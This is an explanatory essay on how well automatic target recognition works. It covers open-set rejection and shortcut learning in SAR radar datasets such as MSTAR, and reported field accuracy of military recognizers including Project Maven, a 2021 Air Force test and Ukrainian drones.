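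None of these tests would show how well simulation-trained networks work on other real ground, because the measured images in SAMPLE and MSTAR come from the same collection. Adding measured MSTAR images to the training set can also bring back the ground shortcut. Even without those images, researchers can fit a simulator to MSTAR by choosing the ground brightness or roughness that gives the best score on it. Camus and colleagues report one check against this. A team that had never seen the test images simulated other vehicles for a different radar and got similar results on measured data, but the 2025 paper gives no scores for that trial.

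## Vehicles the system was never shown

Engineers can use simulation to add a vehicle to a training set only if they know about it and build a model of it. A system in use will encounter vehicles that nobody planned for, such as farm trucks, buses or a new type of armored car. Open-set recognition is the task of naming the known types while rejecting objects like these as unknown. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists handling novel target categories among its requirements for a radar recognizer.

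### Forced answers and rejection thresholds

A neural network usually computes a score z for each type on its list, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the types on the list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left over for anything else. Suppose the scores for a tank, a personnel carrier and a howitzer are 2, −1 and −2. The formula gives the tank a probability of 94 percent. If all three scores were 10 points lower, as they might be for an object that resembles none of these vehicles, the tank would still get 94 percent, because only the differences between scores matter. A bus can therefore come out as a tank with high probability merely because it looks even less like the other two.

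A rejection threshold lets a recognition system answer "unknown". *Automatic Target Recognition Using HNeT* (English, 2001) describes a simple version for a commercial neural network. The software computes a response for each of three Soviet vehicles and chooses the vehicle with the highest, or answers "other" if all three responses fall below the threshold. English, who worked at a Canadian defense laboratory, set the threshold so that the system rejected 7.7 percent of the real targets, matching the rate in an earlier US Air Force test.

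Developers can measure this drawback using their images of the targets, but they can't measure the benefit the same way because it depends on vehicles they have no images of. English pointed out that nobody can completely define the class "other". He added 298 images of Slicy, a test object that is not a vehicle, to the training set as examples of that class. Learning to reject Slicy may not help the software much in rejecting an unfamiliar vehicle such as a bus.

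### Open space

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They measure how open a test is with

openness = 1 − √(2 × training types / (test types + target types))

where the target types are those the system has to name. If every type in the test is also a target and in the training set, openness is zero. The SAIP test had ten training types, the same ten as targets, and two confusers, which makes it about 5 percent open. If the same classifier worked in an area with 200 types of vehicle, the problem would be 69 percent open.

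Scheirer and colleagues also explain why ordinary classifiers do badly on unknown objects. A support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, puts its boundary in the middle of the gap between two classes and labels everything on either side, however far away. If it learned only from the lengths of vans (4 to 5 meters) and trucks (7 to 9 meters), it would put the boundary at 6 meters and label a 90-meter train a truck.

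They call the region far from any training example open space. The open-space risk of a classifier f is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier answers "truck" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both the open space and the known trucks. The formula gives the share of everything labeled "truck" that is far from any known truck. Suppose lengths can go up to 100 meters, and that anything within 1 meter of a known truck's length counts as near. The classifier labels a range of 94 meters "truck", and 90 of those are open space, so the risk is 96 percent. A second boundary at 12 meters would reduce it to 2 meters out of 6, or 33 percent. Scheirer and colleagues' own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary of this kind.

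If the boundaries are too tight, the classifier will reject real trucks that differ a little from those in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that minimizes

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts.

This works for the train but not for an 8-meter bus, which is as long as the known trucks. To tell the bus from the trucks, the classifier needs another measurement, such as height. How far an unknown vehicle is from the known ones therefore depends on what the sensor records and which features the classifier uses.

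### Two trucks in the SAIP test

The SAIP test shows how much the sensor matters. Its template classifier had no references for two of the test vehicles, an HMMWV (a light four-wheeled army vehicle) and an M35 cargo truck. The table gives how many chips Novak and colleagues report as correctly rejected. The sharpened images are those the team improved with superresolution.

| Resolution | HMMWV rejected (of 244) | M35 rejected (of 255) |
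|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m, sharpened | 223 (91%) | 248 (97%) |
| 0.3 m | 187 (77%) | 251 (98%) |
| 0.5 m | 61 (25%) | 242 (95%) |
| 1.0 m, sharpened | 93 (38%) | 230 (90%) |
| 1.0 m | 22 (9%) | 175 (69%) |

A looser threshold would also let more confusers through, but it would reject fewer real targets. Instead, the classifier rejected more of them at 1.0 meter (5.5 percent) than at 0.3 meters (3.6 percent). At the coarsest resolution, it rejected the HMMWV hardly more often than the vehicles it was supposed to recognize, so by this measure of similarity the HMMWV was no longer in open space.

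The classifier usually mistook the HMMWV, a light utility vehicle, for an M113, a tracked armored personnel carrier. This mistake accounts for 37 of the 57 errors at 0.3 meters and 145 of the 222 at 1.0 meter. The M113 is the shortest of the ten vehicles with templates, which may be why it was the closest match.

The choice of confuser also changes the overall score. At 0.5 meters, Novak and colleagues report that the classifier labeled 84.1 percent of all chips correctly. Their counts imply that it would have scored 92.2 percent with only the M35 as a confuser and 82.6 percent with only the HMMWV.

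Unfamiliar vehicles would also add to the false alarms in a wide-area search. The estimate of 14,000 false alarms a day for the Global Hawk drone came from a test on clutter that did not include these two trucks. In a separate test, the final two-pass classifier misidentified 110 of 194 HMMWV chips as targets. If the area searched each day held 10,000 vehicles that were misidentified at the same rate, and the earlier stages passed all of them, they would add about 5,700 false alarms a day.

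### Easy and hard confusers

The MSTAR program used two American howitzers, the M109 and M110, as confusers in its standard test but never released their images to the public, so other researchers had to substitute different vehicles. English used six of the seven public MSTAR types that weren't among the three targets, leaving out the BRDM-2. He expected them to cause more false alarms than the howitzers, since all six were Soviet designs, like the targets, and each target had a similar vehicle among them. His system still did better than the published MSTAR baseline, but the difference in confusers makes it hard to say by how much.

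Hu, Liu and Wu (2009) show how much such a substitution can matter in *SAR Target Feature Extraction and Recognition Based on Improved Clustering-based Discriminant Analysis*. Their system first removes the ground from each chip. Because a vehicle looks different from different sides, the system then groups the training images of each type into clusters and finds features that separate the clusters of different types. A test chip gets the label of the nearest training image, or no label if that image is too far away. They set the distance threshold so that the system accepted about 90 percent of the chips of the three targets, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72.

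At this threshold, the system labeled 28.8 percent of the 2S1 howitzer chips, 8.8 percent of the ZIL-131 truck chips and 7.3 percent of the D7 bulldozer chips as targets. The same classifier therefore had a false-alarm rate of 18.1 percent with the howitzer and bulldozer as confusers, but only 8.0 percent with the truck and bulldozer. Both tests are 13 percent open by Scheirer and colleagues' formula, which depends on the number of unknown types but not on how much they resemble the known ones.

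Different research groups tested with different pairs of vehicles. Hu and colleagues list two earlier methods with false-alarm rates of 34.3 and 45.3 percent on the pair with the howitzer, and three with rates of 17 to 20.8 percent on the pair with the truck. Ranking all five together could easily mislead, because the lower rates may reflect an easier test rather than better methods.

One of the three methods tested on the easier pair used MINACE filters, which David Casasent and Rohit Patnaik developed for MSTAR over several years. A MINACE filter is a template that gives a high output where the image matches it. Each target has several filters, which cover different ranges of aspect angle. A setting called c determines how much variation a filter tolerates. A more tolerant filter recognizes the target under more conditions but also mistakes more confusers for targets. Hu and colleagues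 quote results for a 2006 version that detected 90 percent of the targets and correctly named 86.5 percent of all targets. It misidentified 17.5 percent of the truck and bulldozer chips as targets.

In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) tried a design that later became common, using eight of the ten public types as targets and the other two as confusers. They also tested whether a different classifier, with all ten types as targets, could reject chips that contained only clutter.

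Confuser vehicles in a test are no longer really unknown if the developer has already tuned the system on them. In *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2005) chose the setting c using a validation set that contained confusers and clutter. Their 2007 test on ten vehicle types, in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, was stricter because they kept all confusers and clutter out of both training and validation. In both tests, the system had to work without being given the direction the vehicle faced, which most earlier studies had assumed would be available.

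### Neural networks and held-out types

*OSAD* (2024), a paper on detecting unfamiliar aircraft in radar images, traces open-set methods from support vector machines to OpenMax, the first for deep networks. OpenMax estimates the probability that an object belongs to no known type. Other methods train a network on artificial unknowns, measure how well a network reconstructs an image, or measure how far an image's features are from those of a typical example of each type.

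Radar researchers have adapted several of these ideas. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reviews versions that use support vector machines, generative networks and adversarial training, and others that add new types to the list as they appear. It argues that these methods ignore the physical characteristics of radar targets, which limits how well they generalize.

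The older confuser tests are easy to miss in this literature. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first work on open-set recognition for ATR, although Novak and colleagues had published the SAIP results 25 years earlier. Their framework adds a module of binary classifiers that takes the known categories into account. They report that it outperformed many other open-set methods on the DSIAC collection, the Army's public infrared images that Safdar and colleagues later used.

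Most radar studies create unknowns by holding out some of the MSTAR types. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) is typical, with six known types and four unknown. It trains the network to reject unknowns by using only the known types. In each training round, the software picks four of the six at random and treats the other two as unknown. This allows 15 combinations, none of which includes the four types reserved for the final test.

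There are also 210 ways to choose four unknown types out of ten. Hu and colleagues' system accepted the howitzer about four times as often as the bulldozer, so the result for one set of four may be a poor guide to the results for others. Researchers could test many of these sets and report the worst scores as well as the average.

Out-of-distribution detection is a related approach that flags any image unlike the training data, whatever the reason. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined one such method on fifty networks of the same design. The method measures the distance between the features a network computes for an image and their nearest neighbors in a reference set, here an enlarged version of the simulated SAMPLE images. It flags the image if this distance is larger than about 99 percent of the distances within the reference set.

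The researchers applied the method to 1,345 original SAMPLE images, which cover a slightly wider range of depression angles than the reference set. With one network, the method flagged 45 to 51 percent of them, depending on how many neighbors it used. With another network of the same design, it flagged 91 to 94 percent. Yet the fifty networks classified these images very well on average, so a flag may only mean that a known vehicle appears under slightly different conditions. Because the flag rate varies so much between networks, anyone using the flags to decide which images an analyst should check would have to reset the threshold for every newly trained network.

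### Whether MSTAR types can stand in for unknown vehicles

One advantage of holding out MSTAR types is that their images come from the same radar at the same resolution as the training images, so a system can't reject them just by detecting a different sensor. Another is that some of the types look alike, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, which makes the test harder than one using civilian cars.

But the ground is a problem here too. Shaya showed that a network could identify 73 percent of the MSTAR vehicles from the ground alone. When a researcher holds out a vehicle type, the ground it stood on is usually missing from the training set too. A system could then seem to recognize that the vehicle is unfamiliar when it is only reacting to the ground. The table shows what would happen if a system relied entirely on the ground.

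| Vehicle | Ground | Correct answer | Answer based on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Same as in training | Its name | Its name |
| Unknown | Not in training | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known | Not in training | Its name | Unknown |
| Unknown | Same as a known vehicle's | Unknown | The known vehicle's name |

The usual held-out test contains mostly the first two cases, in which both approaches give the same answer. In the field, a system that relied on the ground would reject known vehicles at every new site and misname any unknown vehicle parked on familiar-looking grass. Researchers could test how far real open-set systems depend on the ground by pasting held-out vehicles onto the ground of known ones, and known vehicles onto new ground, as Peng and colleagues did for ordinary classifiers. They could also hide the vehicle and check whether the system still rejects held-out types more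 often than known ones.

The SAIP test was better in this respect because it tested known types on vehicles that weren't in the training set. The exact patch of ground was new for both the known types and the two confusers, so it couldn't easily separate the two groups. Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the ground before classification. Their system rejected 5.6 percent of the BTR-70 chips, all of which showed the same vehicle as the training images, but 10.2 percent of the BMP-2 chips and 13.8 percent of the T-72 chips, which included other vehicles of the same types. This suggests that even with the ground removed, a test that reuses the training vehicles understates how often the system wrongly rejects known types.

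Ten military types are also a poor sample of the vehicles in an inhabited area, where most would be civilian. Adding the 40 civilian types from ATRNet-STAR wouldn't solve this, because a system could reject them by image quality, as in the SOC-50 split. A fair test needs known and unknown vehicles that the same radar recorded at the same sites, with both groups moved between patches of ground.

### A library with gaps

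A system's training images can also include a vehicle but not show it from the angle at which the system must later recognize it. Shaya tested what happens when only some types in a library have this gap, using the 40 types of ATRNet-STAR and two depression angles, A and B. Thirty types, the library types, had 115 training chips at each angle. The other ten, the missing types, had all 230 of their training chips at angle A. Shaya then tested the network at angle B. The experiment was run four times, with a different group of ten each time, so that every type was missing once.

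For comparison, Shaya used networks trained on 230 chips of every type at angle A and none at angle B. The missing types had the same number of images in both cases, so any difference in their scores must come from what the network learned about the other types.

| Angle A → angle B | Accuracy when no type has images at B | Missing types | Library types | Missing types' chips labeled as a library type |
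|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

The additional images of other vehicles made the missing types harder to recognize. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on them fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, and for one group of ten it was 2.7 percent. The network labeled 89.5 percent of the missing types' chips as library types, compared with 75 percent for even guessing among all 40 types. About 98 percent of the wrong answers were library types, compared with 77 percent if errors were spread evenly over the other 39 types. Even at the 15-degree gap, 84 percent of the wrong answers were library types.

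Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to use the viewing angle as a clue to the type. In training, every chip at angle B showed one of the thirty library types. Let v be the evidence from the vehicle's appearance, m a missing type and ℓ a library type. If the appearance and the angle were independent pieces of evidence, the odds of m against ℓ for a chip at angle B would be

P(v | m) / P(v | ℓ) × P(B | m) / P(B | ℓ).

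Half of the training chips of each library type were at angle B, so P(B | ℓ) is ½. For a missing type, P(B | m) is zero, so the product is zero however much the vehicle looks like type m. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, because a vehicle's appearance changes with the angle and networks never learn probabilities of exactly zero. But training still pushes them toward the library types whenever an image looks as if it came from angle B.

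The viewing angle is therefore a shortcut, since it predicts the vehicle's type in the training data but not once the system is in use. Cutting out the background wouldn't remove this shortcut, because the angle also affects how the vehicle looks.

Alternatively, the network's features for the library types may fit images at angle B better because it had seen those types at that angle, without its having learned any general rule about the angle. One could check this without further training by letting the networks choose only among the ten missing types. If the network with the partial library then did as well on them as the one with no images at angle B, it could still tell the missing types apart, and its bias toward the library types would explain most of the loss.

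Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications of the wrong vehicle. The network did misidentify the vehicles, but it could not answer "unknown", and Shaya reports no confidence scores. A rejection threshold might catch some of these errors, but it might also miss many because the network was trained on chips of other vehicles from the same angle.

A user would find the problem hard to notice because the library types scored between 69 and 86 percent at the test angle. An overall score would hide it too, because the partial library raised average accuracy. At the 45-degree gap, the average over all 40 types was about 54 percent with the partial library and 22 percent when no type had images at that angle. Testers can find the problem by reporting accuracy separately for the types that lack images at the test angle.

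The best solution is to fill the gaps, and Shaya suggests that simulated images could help. But if a developer added simulated images at angle B only for the missing types, every simulated image at that angle would show a missing type, and every real one would show a library type. The network could learn to separate the two groups by whether an image looks simulated, and would again label a real image of a missing type as a library vehicle. Adding simulated images of all 40 types at that angle would weaken this cue, though the missing types would still have no real images there.

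## From the test range to the field

Shaya's network scored 22 percent when it was trained on vehicles viewed at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested on them at 60. An experimental Air Force program did about as badly in 2021 after a similar change of view. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, publicly described the test, and Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

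### The Air Force test of 2021

At first the program performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. According to Simpson, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

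Simpson was well placed to know the result, so this is better evidence than most public accounts of military recognizers. But it is a rough figure from a speech, with no published test report to support it. He didn't give the number of images or explain what counted as a right answer. A score of 25 percent is no better than guessing if the program had to choose among four kinds of missile, but far better than guessing, though still poor, if it had to find missiles somewhere in a large scene.

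The test is a case of distribution shift, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed. Any of the three could have lowered the score of a program that looked only at the missiles. A missile's outline and bright parts are different from above than from the side. A second sensor may record less detail. A program that had only needed to find one missile in an image might also handle several badly.

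To show that the program had learned a shortcut, someone would have to show that it relied on a cue that held only in the first set of data. The Air Force could have tested for this by moving the missile to other ground while keeping the sensor and angle the same, or by hiding the missile and checking whether the program still reported one. Simpson mentioned no such test. He blamed "the wrong training data", which fits a shortcut and a missing viewing angle equally well.

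The program was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence (90 percent) didn't match how often it was right (25 percent). An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected 10 errors in every 100 answers, but the program made 75.

A developer can calibrate a recognizer by adjusting its confidence on held-out images until it matches the share of right answers. The adjustment is only reliable for similar images. If the Air Force program was right 90 percent of the time with the first sensor, an average confidence of 90 percent was correct for that sensor, but this calibration would not have lowered it when the sensor changed.

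Confidence scores can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated. If the program was 95 percent confident when it was right and 88 percent when it was wrong, its average confidence would be about 90 percent, and an operator could remove the errors by rejecting answers below a threshold between those numbers. If it was 90 percent confident in every answer, no threshold would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Simpson's two figures are consistent with either case.

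Defense One described a test of an experimental program, not a failure in use. But a 2026 report by Katie Livingstone for Air Force Times described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions".

### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Much more is public about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now covers two easily confused things, as the think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven's recognizers label objects in images. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, displays those labels on a map alongside many other kinds of intelligence and helps officers assign weapons to targets. Officers can find the map useful even if the recognizers are often wrong.

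Nearly all the public accuracy figures come through one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. An excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), describes how the project's first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought they could only improve there. Other figures appear in her interview with The Wire China and in two reviews of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

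| Place or period | Reported result | Route to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Manson's book, via Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | Manson's book, via *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | Manson's interview |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Detection scores of 10–30% | Manson's interview |
| Figures published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for people | Bloomberg |
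| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | Ten wrong detections per square kilometer | Manson's book, via *Point, click, destroy* |

These results measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The Somalia figure is the share of the software's reports that were wrong. The 2024 figure appears to be the share of objects it identified correctly. A recognizer that finds 60 of 100 tanks and labels 120 other objects as tanks has a detection rate of 60 percent, but two-thirds of its reports are wrong.

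Accounts of the 2024 figures also differ. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) applies them to identifying tanks and says the software's score drops to 30 percent in snow. Livingstone applies them to identifying objects in general and says the score falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Both writers credit Bloomberg, so their agreement on the main numbers is not independent confirmation.

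The 84 percent figure for people is also hard to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Someone may have measured one later, but neither retelling gives the number of people tested, the images they saw or the time they had.

### From desert to jungle to snow

The first recognizers in Somalia examined each video frame separately. When the software detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next, the label flickered. This distracted the drone analysts, who soon stopped using the software. It also labeled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the following year, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

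Accuracy improved in the desert and then collapsed in the Philippines. Manson attributes the drop to different objects and a mostly green background. The change in background makes a shortcut more plausible here than in the Air Force test. If most of the training video showed dusty yellow ground, a network could have learned to report anything of another color, which would be useless in a jungle. But unfamiliar objects could also have caused the drop, just as either the background or the weather could have lowered the scores on the Comanche images. Pasting objects from the desert video onto jungle backgrounds, or filming the same truck in both places, would have helped to separate the two causes.

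In Ukraine, the recognizers failed on snow and on tanks. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, so commanders couldn't use them to judge whether a strike had worked. A wrecked tank is a familiar vehicle in a new condition, and training only on intact tanks doesn't teach a recognizer to put wrecked ones in a separate category.

The Maven team responded by collecting more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asking its suppliers to retrain the algorithms. Manson says the scores then began to recover but doesn't say how far. The recovery shows that the old training data had been inadequate, but not in what way. New images from Ukraine would help both a network that had not been trained on images of tanks in snow and one that had been relying on the color of sand.

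Retraining could even have added a shortcut. Tanks in a column are close together on a road and in the open, so a network could learn to look for dark shapes on roads. It would then do well on other pictures of the column and worse on a single tank under trees. Testers could check for this by scoring isolated vehicles separately, but no such scores are public.

The way the team chose algorithms may also have made the selected ones look better than they were. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. Suppose all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 50 percent and the team had tested each one on a different set of 100 images. Chance alone would spread the scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best 24 would average about 62 percent. On new images, those 24 would average about 50 percent.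 The real algorithms surely differed in quality, and the team may have chosen them on other grounds, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

Kraus reports that on its record day in Ukraine, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass on 267 possible targets. At ten wrong detections per square kilometer, the recognizers would produce 267 wrong detections in an area about five kilometers on a side. The SAIP radar system of 1997 had about 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer after its last stage, but it worked with radar images of terrain in Alabama. Maven's sensors, thresholds and surroundings were different, so the higher rate doesn't mean that recognizers got worse.

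### What improved in 2025

Officials have since described rapid progress, mostly in speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the US government, took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2022. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that latency, the delay before the models deliver their detections, had improved by 80 percent in a year. He called this the best measure of the agency's year but gave no figure for accuracy.

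Whitworth explained that the task is so difficult because an object of interest typically fills about 0.02 percent of a satellite's field of view. A vehicle fills about a tenth of an MSTAR chip, a share 500 times as large.

CSIS likewise reports that the performance of the Maven Smart System has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment found that about 20 people using the system could match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. An NGA official told Manson that the military could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after the addition of large language models. These are large gains in productivity, but a faster process also passes on mistakes faster unless the share of mistakes falls or people catch more of them.

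The NGA has started to evaluate accuracy more formally. In August 2024, it announced a common standard for judging how robust and reliable computer vision models are, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. By the following year, the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation should mean that someone inside the government has measured the models' accuracy, but the agency doesn't appear to have published the results.

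Manson reports mixed results for newer models. After a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025 that an algorithm could recognize a Chinese destroyer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says it could do so "sometimes", and that target recognition on the drones meant for a war in the Pacific "has not been successful". Some of the reasons she gives, such as late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting one algorithm to many makes of drone, have little to do with recognition. Others concern recognition itself. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she describes how sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship.

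Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, takes a much more favorable view in *Sensing the Threat* (2026), calling computer vision mature and arguing that institutions, not technology, are holding it back. This claim is about detecting changes at a site and tracking an object over time. Pierson is more cautious about identifying a vehicle precisely enough to attack it, such as telling a T-72 from a T-90, and warns that models trained on a fixed dataset may quickly become obsolete. An analyst could therefore find the software very useful for spotting new activity at a base, while a targeting officer would be right to distrust its vehicle identifications.

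Pierson gives no accuracy figures either, so the best-known numbers for Maven are still those from 2024. They may badly understate what current models can do, because the models have had two more years of data and development, and computer vision in general has improved a great deal. It would be a mistake to quote 60 percent as Maven's accuracy today, but there is no public figure to replace it.

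### Hidden targets and human operators in Ukraine

An enemy also tries not to be recognized. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre retells a story he heard from Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, about eight Marines who all got past a person detector the agency had sponsored. The account is second-hand, with no public test report, and the Marines were trying to deceive the detector, so the result doesn't measure the detector's ordinary accuracy.

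Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose partly autonomous drones are in use at the front. He told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

Matviyuk's statement is more believable because he sells such drones and has little to gain from understating what they can do. It is still one developer's impression, with no test conditions or count of targets. Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's figures for Maven support it, but the comparison is weak because Maven's 60 percent comes from different sensors and software, and neither retelling gives the number of objects that were camouflaged.

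Ukraine has an enormous amount of real combat footage, which the developers of earlier recognizers lacked. In December 2024, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters that the system had gathered two million hours of video since 2022 and that AI could learn from it. The footage shows vehicles in mud, smoke and snow, many of them damaged or partly covered, conditions that no test range could match.

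Crews point their cameras at what they have already noticed. If neither the crew nor the labeler sees a camouflaged vehicle in a video, the labeler will mark that patch of forest as empty. Training on that label teaches the network to ignore the kind of vehicle it most needs to find. Testing on footage labeled the same way hides the problem, because the network is scored as correct when it misses what the labeler missed. Developers could reduce the error by going back to earlier footage after a vehicle has revealed itself, for example by moving or firing, and labeling it where it had been hiding.

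Near-duplicates are an even bigger problem in video than in the radar chips. At 25 frames a second, a one-minute clip contains 1,500 pictures of the same vehicle on the same ground. If a developer divides frames at random, most clips will have frames in both the training and test sets. Testing on whole weeks and whole sections of the front that were left out of training would give a much better idea of how well a recognizer will work next month.

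Some systems that news reports describe as AI targeting don't recognize targets at all. York describes long-range Ukrainian drones that attack Russian oil refineries. When jamming blocks satellite signals, the drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data. Planners choose the refinery in advance, and it doesn't move. Successful attacks show that the drones can navigate, but aren't evidence that they can tell a tank from a truck.

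All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Livingstone have a human operator make the final decision to strike. Matviyuk says this is to protect civilians. The companies want to automate more of the operator's work, so this limit may not last. American policy is looser than officials sometimes suggest. As Manson points out to Hendrix, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each target.

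The operator's review can also hide the recognizer's errors from outsiders. If an operator rejects nine false detections and approves one real tank, the public sees one successful strike, which depended on both the operator and the software. It is also unclear how much the operator contributes, since someone with many detections to review may stop examining them closely. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

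### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike led many people to ask whether a recognizer had made a fatal mistake. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base.

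Early findings pointed to old target data that still listed the site as military. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had also found too much reliance on AI. According to a Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an American analyst had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database. The summary also reports that some staff at the command in charge of the strikes expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

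None of this describes a recognizer that misclassified a school as a military building, so the strike is not evidence about the accuracy of target recognition or about shortcuts. It does show that users may rely on a system for a check that its supplier says is not its job. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the full review was still secret in September. Its headline reduces the investigators' findings to one cause, but the article also lists outdated intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

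### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

On a test range, the crew knows where every vehicle stands, but in a war nobody has a complete list of vehicle positions. Analysts can estimate how many of a recognizer's reports are wrong by checking some of them, either by looking at the images again or by using another sensor. But they can't count the vehicles it missed, because they don't know how many were there.

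One way to estimate the total is to compare two searches of the same area. If the recognizer finds a vehicles, human analysts find b, and m vehicles are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a vehicle the recognizer misses is no harder than any other for the analysts to find. Camouflage breaks that assumption. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles in the open and 100 hidden so well that neither search finds them. The recognizer finds 60 of the visible ones, the analysts find 80, and 48 are on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 80 / 48 = 100 vehicles, so the recognizer appears to detect 60 percent of them, when it actually detects 60 of 200, or 30 percent.

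Matviyuk's "less than half" has the same weakness. It can only cover targets that someone eventually found, so the real share could be even lower.

Strikes don't establish whether the recognizer identified the target correctly, either. An explosion may destroy the evidence, the site is often behind enemy lines, and the people who judge the damage from images may be using the same recognizers that couldn't tell a wreck from a working tank.

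The government knows more than it publishes. According to Kraus, Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Some results are kept secret for good reason, since an enemy who knew that a recognizer failed in snow could plan around it, but secrecy also makes the recognizers worse. Pierson writes that security classification rules routinely keep developers from getting the images they need to retrain their models as adversaries adapt. A company may therefore learn that its algorithm failed but never see the images it failed on.

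The results that become public are not a random sample. *Point, click, destroy* describes how a shepherd walked into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. The story shows what the software can do, but the team had picked a video in which a person had been slow. A fair comparison would use videos chosen before anyone knew how the analyst or the software had done, including any in which the analyst saw something Maven missed.

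Accounts of failure are selective too. Simpson described the Air Force program to warn about training data, and a test that went smoothly would not have served that purpose. Manson interviewed hundreds of people and reports both successes and failures, but Kraus says Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

Military exercises offer a partial solution, because the organizers know where the practice targets are. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers, developers and testers worked together and units fired at practice targets. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The paper gives no scores for the algorithm from before or after this work.

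The Army could record detections, misses and false alarms at each exercise, separately for each kind of weather and terrain, and have outside evaluators with security clearances check the results. It could do something similar in a war zone with its own vehicles, counting misses as well as false alarms because it already knows where those vehicles are. The Army would still learn little about how well the system detects enemy vehicles, which look different and whose crews are trying to stay hidden.

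## Why the warnings changed practice slowly, and how civilian machine learning compares

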